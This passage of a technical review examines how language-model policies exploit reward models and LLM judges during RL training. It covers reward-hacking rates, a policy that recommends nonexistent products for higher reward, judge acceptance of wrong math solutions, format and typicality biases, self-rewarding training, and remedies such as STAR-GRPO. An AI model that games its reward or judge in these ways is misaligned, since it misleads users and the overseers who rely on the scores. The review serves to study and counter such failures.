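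For each of 64 prompts, Abahana compared answers at successive checkpoints. A transition counted as reward hacking if the reward model's score rose while Claude's fell. On a question about tax software, for example, an early answer named real products and a later one recommended products that don't exist. The reward model's score rose from −0.375 to −0.198, while the outside scores fell from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4.

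Reward hacking was most common in PPO without a KL penalty, where it made up 37 of 256 transitions, or 14.5%. The rate was 10.9% between steps 200 and 400 and again between steps 400 and 600, then rose to 18.8% between steps 600 and 1,000. That increase is five more prompts out of 64, over an interval twice as long. The strength of the KL penalty didn't have a consistent effect. A coefficient of 0.01 gave a rate of 0.8%, but the stronger penalty of 0.03 gave 9.4%.

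Random variation between answers could produce much of this reward hacking. In the same run without a KL penalty, the reward rose while Claude's score fell in 37 transitions, which are the cases of reward hacking. The reverse happened in 30, both scores rose in 26, and both fell in 27. In the other 136, at least one score stayed the same. If the two scores had moved independently and at random, each of the four combinations would have occurred about 30 times, so 37 is only slightly more than chance would give.

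Across all settings, among transitions in which both scores changed, the reward model's score rose in 227 and fell in 221. A policy that exploits its reward should push the score up much more often than down. Differences between two sampled answers may therefore account for many of the cases that look like reward hacking.

The diversity measures are *distinct-1*, the number of different words in an answer divided by its total number of words, and *distinct-2*, the same ratio for pairs of adjacent words. A third measure counts repeated three-word sequences. All three are calculated on one answer at a time, so they can detect repetition within an answer but not a model that gives the same answer every time. For example, a 50-word answer with 40 different words has a distinct-1 of 0.8, and eight identical copies of it would each score 0.8 as well.

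Abahana used the measures to predict reward hacking before it happened. A logistic regression took the state of an answer at one checkpoint and estimated whether the next transition would be reward hacking. Its coefficients, on a common scale, were:

| Feature before the transition | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Claude's score | +0.96 |
| Length | +0.48 |
| Distinct-1 | +0.45 |
| Reward model's score | −0.43 |
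| Repeated three-word sequences | −0.34 |
| Distinct-2 | −0.29 |

If low diversity came before exploitation, both distinct measures should have negative coefficients and repetition a positive one. Only distinct-2 has the expected sign. But the features are correlated (longer answers tend to have a lower distinct-1, for example), so the individual signs are not reliable evidence for or against that order.

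The two scores in the table have a simpler explanation. When an answer has a high score from Claude and a low one from the reward model, Claude's score has more room to fall and the reward model's has more room to rise, which are the changes that define reward hacking. Even if the policy stayed the same, a new answer would tend to score closer to the average on both. The predictor was moderately good, but it had to flag around 180 transitions to catch about 30 of the 38 cases in the test data. The same prompts could also appear in both the training and the test data.

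Abahana publishes no curve of diversity over training, so it is unclear whether diversity falls before, during or after the reward and judge scores diverge. The study reuses stored outputs and adds no new seeds. Plotting distinct-2 against the judge scores at each checkpoint would be a start, but a proper test would need many answers to the same prompt at each checkpoint.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives better evidence on timing. Wang trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. The judge rated how likely each solution was to be right, but did not see the correct answer. Wang had the correct answers and could count how many wrong solutions the judge accepted.

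The onset of exploitation in these runs is defined as the step at which the share of wrong answers the judge accepts has risen 30% of the way from its initial value to 100%. For a judge that initially accepts 27% of wrong answers, this threshold is about 49%. The table covers four of the judges used with the 0.5B policy. Before training, the policy's greedy accuracy on 200 unseen problems was 33%.

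| Judge | Onset (step) | Judge's acceptance of all answers, start → step 150 | Greedy accuracy at step 150 | Accuracy of sampled training answers, start → peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 13 | 62% → 100% | 2% | 22% → 22% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 14 | 68% → 100% | 9% | 22% → 31% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17 | 57% → 91% | 25% | 24% → 39% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49 | 47% → 58% | 33% | 23% → 47% |

Under three of these judges, randomly sampled answers became more accurate at first, though greedy accuracy hardly improved. After 50 steps with the 3B judge, sampled accuracy on the unseen problems had risen by 13 points and greedy accuracy by 0.4. Wang concludes that the samples were concentrating on the answers that were already most likely under the policy. The same happened when an answer key replaced the judge, so this loss of variety doesn't depend on a flawed reward.

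Exploitation usually began before concentration was complete. In 33 of 42 runs, it began before the period in which sampled accuracy was highest. It began earliest under the OLMo judge, where sampled accuracy never rose. This counts against the idea that answers must become alike before a policy can exploit a judge's flaws, at least for weak judges and small policies. But Wang inferred concentration from accuracy without measuring variety directly, and a policy could have concentrated on wrong answers that the judge accepted.

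### Which flaws pass from judge to policy

A preference judge can acquire a strong bias from very little data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 71,600 pairs of better and worse answers, after removing every example that contained the format under study. They then added a few pairs in which only the preferred answer had a list. They tested the result on 200 pairs of answers that were identical except for the list.

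Without the added pairs, the reward model preferred the version with the list 51% of the time. Adding pairs equal to 0.14% of the dataset, or about 100 pairs, raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%. The large effect of so few pairs is less surprising given that the rest of the data contained no lists.

The policy then learns the bias. For direct preference optimization, Zhang and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the highest- and lowest-ranked. They report that the policy easily exploits format biases, especially when training repeatedly samples and scores new answers, and argue that format is easier to change than quality. The bias would matter most when the five answers are about equally good.

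The study gives no figures on how similar the answers were. The 77.5% preference shows only how often an answer with the list beats an otherwise identical one. Calculating leverage would require knowing how many points the list adds.

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) examined which judge errors affect questions outside the training set. In 814 runs, they trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" always earned 0.5.

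Grader errors with no pattern hardly carried over to new questions. One grader rewarded a fixed but arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, the policy had memorised individual rewarded mistakes, so the grader accepted 83% to 85% of its wrong answers on the training questions. On new questions, the grader accepted only 35% to 36%, about the rate expected by chance.

Errors about a kind of question did carry over to new questions of that kind. The training data contained twelve questions about capitals of former states that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. A strict judge built from Qwen3.5-9B rejected eleven of those answers, and after 120 steps the policy refused to answer 98% of new questions about former-state capitals it had known. Yue and Vance then set the twelve verdicts by hand and left everything else unchanged. With a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key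 did, switching the twelve from accepted to rejected raised refusals from 5% to 90%.

The judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but at this level of strictness it accepted only answers above 98%. Suppose seven of eight samples are "Rome" and one is "I don't know". The refusal has an advantage of −2.65 if the judge accepts "Rome" and +2.65 if it rejects "Rome", so a small difference in the judge's confidence reverses the update. As with the planted features, though, training can reinforce the refusal only if the policy sometimes produces it, so a lack of variety would delay the damage.

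The policy could still name the capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused. Overall accuracy and refusal rates didn't reveal the problem, because training against an equally strict grader with random errors produced about as many refusals, spread over other questions. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because they shared the same bias.

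These results support the earlier distinction between noise and fixed bias, but they also suggest that a policy can exploit a bias on new prompts only if it can recognise the feature the judge favours. Style is one such feature. In all eight runs with a grader that rewarded long answers, the policy also wrote longer answers to new questions. But the study tested the policies only at the end of training and didn't measure diversity or reward spread, so it can't show whether these tendencies grew faster as answers became more alike.

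### More optimization and unfamiliar answers

Exploitation can appear late simply because training has continued for longer. Suppose answers start at 200 words, where their true quality is 5, and quality peaks at 6 at 400 words before falling to 5 at 600. If the judge adds one point per 100 words, its scores at these lengths are 7, 10 and 11. A policy that steadily lengthens its answers improves at first and then gets worse, while its reward rises throughout. The judge's bias never changes, and the answers needn't become more alike.

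In the weak-verifier medical run, HealthBench scores rose until step 200 and then declined, and by the end answers were 4.1 times their original length. Neither the number of steps nor the policy's distance from its starting point alone determines when exploitation starts. In Wang's runs, exploitation began at a KL divergence of 5.0 to 7.3 nats per answer for the 0.5B policy under the 3B judge, and at 13.5 to 15.8 for the 1.5B policy under the 7B judge.

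Training also moves the policy toward answers that the judge has never seen. Liu and colleagues measured their judges' agreement on answers from a pool of other models, and Mahmoud and colleagues measured their verifiers' agreement on answers from the untrained policy. Neither measurement guarantees accuracy on answers the policy writes after hundreds of training steps. In Wang's runs with the 0.5B policy, the 7B judge accepted 16% of wrong answers before training and 47% between steps 101 and 150. The judge and its acceptance threshold hadn't changed, but the policy had moved toward mistakes that the judge was bad at detecting.

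In the additive model, this is an increase in the bonus, so leverage can grow even if the answers in a group differ in quality as much as before.

The general name for this mismatch is *distribution shift*, and it can also involve the prompts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the policy every 20 steps on prompts unlike those used in training, using both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. It tracks the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge does not. A growing share shows that the policy has learned something that raises the training judge's scores even on new prompts. It does not show whether the cause is longer training, unfamiliar answers or a smaller quality spread.

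Retraining the judge partway through a run could help separate these causes. A team could collect reliable labels for the policy's recent answers, use them to update a copy of the judge, and continue training from the same checkpoint in two branches, one with the old judge and one with the updated judge. Both branches would start with the same quality spread and number of completed steps. If exploitation slowed only with the updated judge, the old judge's errors on recent answers would be the likely cause. If exploitation continued equally fast in both branches, and the updated judge was no more accurate on those answers than the old one, the retraining would have failed to fix the judge, and the result would not show whether the quality spread was a cause.

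## Models that judge themselves, and bias as a cause of lost diversity

In the first section, lost diversity leads to stronger judge bias. Judge bias could also reduce diversity, if judges prefer the answers a model is already most likely to give. In some training methods, the policy judges its own answers, so its writing and judging change together.

### Chosen and rejected answers that grow alike

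In *self-rewarding* training, a model writes several answers to each prompt, grades them itself and trains on the grades. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran this method for four rounds on Llama-3.1-8B in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*. In each round, the model scored its answers on a five-point scale, and direct preference optimization (DPO) then trained it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one.

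The researchers tracked how these pairs changed by having GPT-4o-mini rescore them and by comparing the network's internal representations of the two answers. Over the rounds, the score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank by a factor of nine, and the representations became more similar.

This result comes closer than any run described so far to showing that the spread in answer quality narrows during training, because an outside judge supplied the scores. But the gap also depends on how well the model picks its best and worst answers. Suppose the model's own scores contain the self-praise bonus from the earlier worked example, the quality spread starts at 1.0, and GPT-4o-mini scores quality correctly. A ninefold fall in the gap then requires only a sevenfold fall in the quality spread, to about 0.14. The bonus causes the rest of the fall in the gap, because by then it accounts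 for 35% of the variance in the model's own scores and makes the model rank the wrong answer first more often.

A five-point scale could also narrow the gap once most answers deserve top marks. The study gives no figures on how much the paired answers differed in length or style, so we can't tell whether differences in quality shrank faster than differences in the features a judge might overrate.

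Wang and colleagues derive a consequence from the DPO gradient, which for one pair is

$$\nabla L = -\beta\,(1-w)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_+) - \nabla\log\pi(y_-)\big).$$

Here $y_+$ is the chosen answer, $y_-$ the rejected one, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective ties the policy to a reference model. The weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the policy learns to prefer the chosen answer. If $h_+$ and $h_-$ are the representations of the two answers, the last factor satisfies

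$$\big\|\nabla\log\pi(y_+) - \nabla\log\pi(y_-)\big\| \le C\,\|h_+ - h_-\| .$$

When the network represents two answers almost identically, making one more likely and the other less likely requires almost opposite changes to the weights. These changes cancel, so the gradient goes to zero and the model stops learning.

The bound isn't conclusive, because $C$ can differ from pair to pair, and similar representations guarantee a small gradient only if $C$ stays moderate. The proof also treats answers as points in a continuous space, although text is discrete. In the experiments, the baseline didn't stall within four rounds. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 8.7% before training to 13.3%, 17.0%, 17.5% and 19.9%, though its scores on two other benchmarks dipped slightly in the last round.

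### Old answers to reject and newer ones to prefer

The proposed fix takes the two sides of each pair from different models. One round works like this:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers, and the current model scores all fourteen.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one. The lowest-scoring of the fourteen becomes the rejected one, with the current model's own worst answer used if the minimum scores tie.
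3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
4. The future model writes seven more answers. If the best of them outscores the chosen answer, it takes its place.
5. DPO on the revised pairs, starting again from the current model, produces the model for the next round.

Each round of this method trains two models, so Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of it with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as the judge.

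| Model | Self-rewarding, raw | Temporal, raw | Self-rewarding, length-controlled | Temporal, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 3.4% | 8.2% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Llama 8B | 19.7% | 29.4% | 19.9% | 27.9% |
| Llama 70B | 32.9% | 33.7% | 35.6% | 38.7% |
| Qwen 7B | 18.1% | 35.9% | 21.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 27.6% | 35.2% | 25.5% | 30.6% |

Most of the gain came from the old answers. Without the future model, Llama 8B still reached a raw win rate of 29.1% after four rounds.

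Some of the gain comes from longer answers. On Llama 3B, controlling for length removes the whole advantage. In another Llama 8B run, with a separate 13-billion-parameter model as the judge, the second temporal round raised the raw win rate from 31.3% to 35.4% but lowered the length-controlled rate from 26.6% to 19.9%. In the main Llama 8B run, answers ended up 56% longer than the initial model's, compared with 42% longer under ordinary self-rewarding.

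The pairing itself may contribute to this. The rejected answers often come from the initial model, which writes shorter answers, so the chosen answer tends to be longer. Pairs from two models can also pass on a judge's preference for one model's style. In GRPO, that preference cancels out because one policy writes the whole group.

Tests without a judge show smaller gains. On school mathematics problems, accuracy was 53.0% before training, 55.0% after self-rewarding and 56.3% with the temporal method. On a programming test, the figures were 22.0%, 23.8% and 26.2%. So the method seems to improve the model, but much less than the win rates suggest.

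### When learning stalls and when the bias takes over

Wang and colleagues predict that training stalls, whereas the concern about judge bias is that the model keeps training and learns the wrong thing. Either can happen under DPO, depending on how the answers become alike.

DPO, like GRPO with groups of two, depends only on which answer scores higher, not by how much. Suppose we sample seven answers, on average half of them praise themselves and earn the 0.2-point bonus, and the scores have no noise. The top-scoring answer then contains self-praise 57% of the time at a quality spread of 1.0, 80% at 0.2 and 95% at 0.1, and the bottom-scoring answer lacks it just as often. The texts still differ, so the gradient doesn't vanish, and the model learns self-praise. If the answers' wording also converges, the gradient shrinks whichever answer scores higher.

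The same bound limits GRPO. Advantages within a group sum to zero, so the update depends only on differences between the answers' gradients. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences in score, but it can't restore differences between nearly identical texts.

When answers become equal in quality but still differ in style, the judge's bias therefore becomes the main influence on training under DPO and both versions of GRPO, though learning also slows in the version without the division. Learning stalls under all three rules when the answers become nearly identical in every respect.

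In self-rewarding training, the judge changes every round. A model that learns to praise itself in its answers may also, as the judge, come to give self-praise a larger or smaller bonus, so the arithmetic for a fixed bias applies to only one round at a time.

### A preference for the expected

A bias could also be what makes the answers alike. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who label training data favour familiar text, and that models trained on those labels inherit the preference. They call this *typicality bias* and measure familiarity by the probability that a base model gives to an answer. The reward is then

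$$r(y) = q(y) + \alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

where $q$ is true quality, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. In the earlier notation, the irrelevant feature is the base model's log-probability and the bonus per unit is $\alpha$.

In the earlier formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the reward enters through the factor $e^{r/\beta}$. The typicality part of that factor is $e^{\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}/\beta}$, which equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$. The result is

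$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{q(y)/\beta}.$$

The quality factor is the same for equally good answers, so it doesn't affect their relative probabilities. Without the bias, these answers would keep the proportions they had in the base model. Any positive $\alpha$ shifts probability toward the ones that were already common.

Take three equally good jokes about coffee, with base-model probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and let $\alpha$ be 0.5.

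| | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C | Entropy over the jokes (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 1.03 |
| $\beta = 0.5$, exponent 2 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% | 0.85 |
| $\beta = 0.1$, exponent 6 | 95.2% | 4.4% | 0.4% | 0.21 |

Joke C can still overtake joke A if it is better by more than $(\alpha+\beta)\log(0.5/0.2)$, which is 0.55 points in the last row. Without the bias, the threshold would be 0.09 points.

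The main evidence in *Verbalized Sampling* comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The analysis used 6,874 pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt and were rated equally correct. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in typicality went from one standard deviation below average to one above. The bias also seems to extend beyond human labels. On four preference datasets, one of them labelled by GPT-4, five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability 52% to 62% of the time.

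Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, though. A clear, well-organised answer is more helpful than a muddled one with the same facts, and a base model may also assign it a higher probability. Some of the estimated $\alpha$ is therefore probably a reward for real quality.

A larger problem with using the estimate in the formula is that the analysis measured typicality as the average log-probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, the total is a hundred times the average. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the formula gives an exponent of 6.7. But if the reward depends on the per-token average, the exponent for 100-token answers is only 1.06, and the measured bias would barely concentrate the output. Three such answers with the jokes' starting probabilities would go from 50%, 30% and 20% to about 51%,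 30% and 19%. A bias toward high total probability would also favour short answers, since every extra token lowers the total, and this is hard to reconcile with the common preference for long ones.

### Other causes of lost variety

Typicality bias can't be the only cause of lost diversity, because policies trained against a right-or-wrong checker, with no annotators, also lose entropy. In that case the update rule causes the loss.

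Fine-tuning on example answers can increase or reduce the variety of a model's answers. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two answers to the same prompt coincide, or how similar they are, and divided this by the figure for human answers. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as people do. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 on three opinion surveys. On programming problems, the four ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some were more varied than people. Fine-tuning on enough human examples brought the ratios close to 1 on the surveys and moved them toward 1 on the programming problems.

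These experiments had no judge, so they don't contradict the typicality argument. A reward that favours typical text would still concentrate the policy, however much preference data a developer collected. But the experiments show that low variety in a trained model isn't by itself evidence of a biased judge.

Some of the variety also survives under other prompts. Zhang and colleagues propose asking for several answers with their probabilities. On creative writing, this raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for one answer at a time. Much of the gain comes from asking for a list. For jokes, the average diversity score was 30.0 with single requests, 58.8 with a plain list and 62.5 with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from asking for probabilities over simply requesting all the answers. When allowed up to 100 answers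 to simple questions, Llama 8B covered 92% of the valid ones with the plain request and 94% with probabilities, while GPT-4o covered 93% with the plain request and 87% with probabilities.

### A possible feedback loop

Joined together, the two lines of research suggest a loop:

1. The judge favours typical text, and training concentrates the policy on it wherever quality is flat.
2. Answers to the same prompt become more alike, and their quality spread narrows.
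3. The preference for typical text decides more of the ranking.
4. Further updates concentrate the policy even more.

The evidence for the first step is an estimate of the bias and a derivation of its effect. The evidence for the second is the rising similarity and shrinking score gap in the self-rewarding runs, though something other than typicality may have caused both. The third step has not been measured. Testing it would require measuring the quality and base-model probability of every answer in a group at several checkpoints, to see whether typicality explains a growing share of the judge's ranking.

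The loop also weakens as it runs, because the policy's answers differ less in typicality as it concentrates. In the joke example, the standard deviation of the base model's log-probability falls from 0.36 to 0.32 and then 0.12. Bias leverage would therefore rise between the first and last rows only if the quality spread fell by more than a factor of three.

A fixed reference model also limits the loop, because training ends at the exponent $1+\alpha/\beta$. Self-rewarding replaces the reference model every round. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both 0.5, and typicality still measured by the original base model, the exponent would be 4 after three full rounds, and joke A would have 87% of the probability. If the judge is the policy itself and favours whatever it currently finds likely, the exponent would double each round, reaching 8 after three and giving joke A 98%.

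### Guarantees for self-rewarding

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case of this kind and reaches a much more favourable conclusion. In its model, the reward for an answer is the answer's log-probability under the current policy. This is the typicality formula with $\alpha = 1$, no quality term, and the current policy in place of the base model.

They count a prompt as a failure if, after training, the policy gives its own most likely answer a probability of at most $1-\delta$. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they show that after $T$ rounds with $n$ pairs each, the share of failures is at most about

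$$\frac{A + B_T}{m\,\delta}, \qquad A = (nc)^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T = \sqrt{\kappa_0/n}\;\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}.$$

The term $\kappa_0$ captures the effect of the starting policy. It is the average of one divided by the probability that this policy gives its most likely answer. For the jokes, it is $1/0.5 = 2$. The term $c$ is the lowest probability that the policy gives its top answer on any prompt in any round, and $m$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up.

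A policy that spreads its probability thinly has a large $\kappa_0$. Fu and colleagues prove that one round of self-rewarding can't reliably fix this when $\kappa_0$ is about as large as $n$. Repeated rounds can, because $B_T$, the only term that contains $\kappa_0$, shrinks exponentially. They present this as the reason self-rewarding improves models instead of making them degenerate.

The theorem doesn't depend on which answer is correct. If joke A were a wrong answer to a factual question and joke B the right one, the policy would still settle on A, and that outcome would satisfy the theorem. Training gradually removes the effect of the starting policy's uncertainty, but not the effect of which answer it made most likely. Accuracy improves only if the model's most likely answer is right more often than a random sample, which may be common, but the theorem doesn't establish it. The convergence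 Fu and colleagues describe is also what Zhang and colleagues call *mode collapse*, the concentration of a model's output on a few typical answers.

The other assumptions are demanding too. The network must be able to represent the ideal policy, the KL penalty must be weak, and $c$ and $m$ must stay above zero. For long answers, $c$ is tiny. If each token on the most likely path has a probability of 0.9, a 200-token answer has a probability of about $7\times10^{-10}$. With 5,000 pairs per round, $A$ is then about 530, so the bound would far exceed 100% and guarantee nothing. The bound is more informative for short answers, or for policies that are already confident.

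Wang and colleagues' experiments don't test the theorem directly, because their model graded answers with a written rubric. The two theories also agree more than their conclusions suggest. Once a policy gives nearly all its probability to one answer, it has almost no distinct pairs left to learn from.

### Self-play with a hidden answer key

A July 2026 audit of self-play examined what happens when a model's judgment of its own work replaces an answer key. The policies were Qwen3 models solving school mathematics problems. The judge saw each solution but not the official answer. A separate check, hidden from the judge, compared the solutions with the official answers.

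During training, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, but true accuracy stayed at 20% across three random seeds. Even if the judge accepted every correct solution, it must have accepted at least 65% of the wrong ones at the start and at least 92% at the end. The proposed explanation is that a judge shown a finished solution rates how plausible it looks instead of whether it is right. This resembles typicality bias, though plausibility to a judge isn't the same as probability under a base model.

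Across all solutions, the standard deviation of the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts fell from 0.45 to 0.24, while the standard deviation of correctness stayed at 0.40. Anyone who saw only the judge's scores could have concluded that the solutions had become almost equally good. These figures don't measure the spread among solutions to the same problem, so the policy could still have settled on one right or wrong answer for each problem.

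The mistakes also misled judges from the Llama and Gemma families, and a strict panel of three judges still accepted 55% of them. The same pattern appeared without any training when the judge picked the best of several samples in programming and competition mathematics.

When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's solution, the share of wrong solutions it accepted fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. When this procedure was used as the training reward, false acceptances stayed at zero. The procedure requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer it can compare with its own, so it suits mathematics problems but not travel plans or jokes.

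## Two remedies tested: discounting unreliable scores and removing the bias

Two methods from September 2026 also work on open-ended tasks, and both reduce the numerator of bias leverage, $b\sigma_f/\sigma_q$. STAR-GRPO gives less weight to answers whose high score isn't supported by a second score, which reduces the spread of the bias among the answers that still carry weight. BiasReducer edits the reward model to lower the bonus $b$. If a bias gains influence because the quality spread narrows, either remedy should help most late in training, or in groups whose answers are close in quality.

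### How STAR-GRPO discounts a score

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-GRPO*, score every answer twice. One score is the usual training score, and the other, the *anchor*, comes from a second view of the same answer. An update then works as follows:

1. STAR-GRPO subtracts the anchor from the training score to get the gap $D_i$.
2. It converts the gap into a reliability weight between 0 and 1:

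$$w_i = \exp\!\Big(-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\ \tfrac{D_i-m}{s}-c\big)\Big).$$

3. It skips the group if the weights are too small in total or rest on too few answers.
4. It estimates the centre of the group's scores, counting each answer by its weight and limiting the pull of outliers. It also estimates one scale for the whole batch of prompts.
5. It measures each answer's distance from the centre on that scale, squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1, and multiplies it by a factor that depends on the answer's own weight and the group's average weight.

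Here $m$ is the normal gap, $s$ is its typical variation, $c$ is the threshold, and $\lambda$ sets how fast the weight falls. In the medical experiment, $m$ is 0, $s$ is 0.1, $c$ is 1.645 and $\lambda$ is 2, with scores from 0 to 1. A gap of 0.1 leaves the weight at 1, a gap of 0.2 lowers it to 0.49, and a gap of 0.3 lowers it to 0.07. The discount applies only when the training score is the higher of the two, so it doesn't correct scores that the training judge sets too low.

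Applying the weights before normalization matters because one inflated score changes every other advantage in the group. Suppose seven answers score 0 and the eighth has a higher score with a reliability of 0.1. GRPO gives the eighth an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38 each. Multiplying only the eighth advantage by 0.1 afterwards cuts it to +0.26, but the others stay at −0.38. In STAR-GRPO, the eighth gets at most +0.1 and the others get no lower than −0.014 each. The group's average weight weakens the whole update when all eight answers look suspicious. If every weight is 0.5, the update is half as strong.

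The discount doesn't apply to the narrow groups that the leverage argument is about. If both judges score all the answers between 0.8 and 0.9, their scores for any answer can differ by at most 0.1, so every answer keeps full weight under the medical settings. Yet with a quality spread of 0.05, an answer with a bonus of 0.1 would win 92% of comparisons. The threshold would have to shrink with the quality spread to catch such a bonus, but ordinary disagreement between two judges would then trigger the discount constantly.

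The shared scale does affect narrow groups. Dividing by a group's own standard deviation gives narrow groups extra weight, as *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) also notes, and the shared scale removes it. A group whose scores differ a tenth as much then gets advantages roughly a tenth as large, much as it would without the division. But if scores narrow on every prompt together, the shared scale narrows too. A comparison between GRPO and STAR-GRPO therefore tests the discount and the change of scale together.

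### An exploit that a sound score avoids

In one experiment, Tian and colleagues trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. A technical mismatch between the policy and the reward model let outputs earn high scores that the readable text didn't justify. The researchers could compute both this exploitable score and a clean score for the text as a reader would see it.

Ordinary GRPO, trained on the exploitable score, raised that score from −1.9 to 9.6 by step 855. Its answers reached the 2,048-token limit by step 235. STAR-GRPO raised the clean score from 3.1 to 4.9, and the exploitable score ended at −0.6. But STAR-GRPO optimized the clean score and used the exploitable one only to compute the gap.

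In a control run, replacing the faulty score was enough to prevent the exploit. Ordinary GRPO trained on the clean score gained 3.2 points, and its answers averaged 372 tokens near the end of training, compared with 1.8 points and 1,881 tokens for STAR-GRPO. This doesn't show that the discount does harm, because each method was run only once and the two runs averaged the loss over tokens differently. The average reliability weight under STAR-GRPO never fell below 0.98, so the discount was seldom large.

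### Medical answers with a second judge

The other experiment resembles ordinary judge bias more closely. Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, with 16 answers per prompt. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers against a rubric, and both methods optimized that score. For STAR-GRPO, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite supplied the anchor by rating each answer without the rubric. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in training, rescored the policies on the difficult subset of HealthBench with the same rubrics as GPT-4o-mini.

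| Measure | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini's score | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Claude's score | 0.271 | 0.317 |
| Difference between the two | 0.294 | 0.232 |
| Criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and Claude did not | 24.6% | 22.0% |

About three quarters of the reduction in the gap between the two judges' scores comes from Claude giving a higher score, and the rest from GPT-4o-mini giving a lower one. That is encouraging, but the gap is still large, at 42% of GPT-4o-mini's score under STAR-GRPO compared with 52% under GRPO.

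The discount may not explain the whole gain, because STAR-GRPO had information from a second judge, which GRPO lacked. A fairer baseline would train GRPO on the average of the two judges' scores, with the same number of calls. GRPO also scored an answer as zero when a call to GPT-4o-mini failed, while STAR-GRPO ignored it.

Slower training could also have helped STAR-GRPO. Its advantages never exceed 1, while GRPO's can reach 3.9 in a group of 16, and both runs used the same KL coefficient. In the earlier medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues, which also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, outside scores peaked and then fell. A policy that changes more slowly could look better at the same step because it has not yet declined as far. Comparing the policies at equal GPT-4o-mini scores would help rule this out.

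If narrowing makes judge bias matter more, STAR-GRPO's lead over GRPO should grow as the answers in a group become similar in quality. Tian and colleagues plot both runs over time but give figures for only one checkpoint, and they don't separate groups by spread. Even a steadily growing lead would be ambiguous, because exploitation can accumulate under GRPO without any narrowing. The discount also became stricter during training. Early on, Gemini's scores averaged about 0.25 above GPT-4o-mini's, so a typical answer could have gained a bonus of about 0.4 before losing any weight. That margin shrank as the two judges' average scores converged.

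### A bias in both scores

If both views add the same bonus to an answer, the gap between their scores doesn't change. Tian and colleagues prove that any test based only on such gaps then does no better than guessing. If GPT-4o-mini and Gemini both add 0.1 for a longer answer, STAR-GRPO treats the bonus as fully supported.

Judges from different companies share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. Together, the ten gave about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The dependence was stronger among the accurate frontier judges they tested, including those from different providers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families didn't by itself make errors independent when the judges used the same prompt.

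Even a different type of judge may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, faster graders called decision models. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, although some of these may reflect unclear rubrics or disagreement among the human raters. *CARE* (2026) tries to handle shared errors statistically, by modelling hidden influences, such as verbosity, that affect several judges at once.

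These studies measure errors in general, so they don't show how often two judges share a particular stylistic bias. In the medical experiment, the anchor judge worked without the rubric, which may have helped expose answers that met the criteria only superficially. But if both judges favored longer answers, the anchor would not have exposed that bias. Answer lengths could have revealed it, but Tian and colleagues don't report them for the medical runs.

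### Editing the bias out of a reward model

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a second judge by changing how the reward model computes its score. Many reward models turn an answer into a long list of numbers, $h$, and their last layer then computes a weighted sum, $w\cdot h$, plus a constant. BiasReducer changes only the weights $w$.

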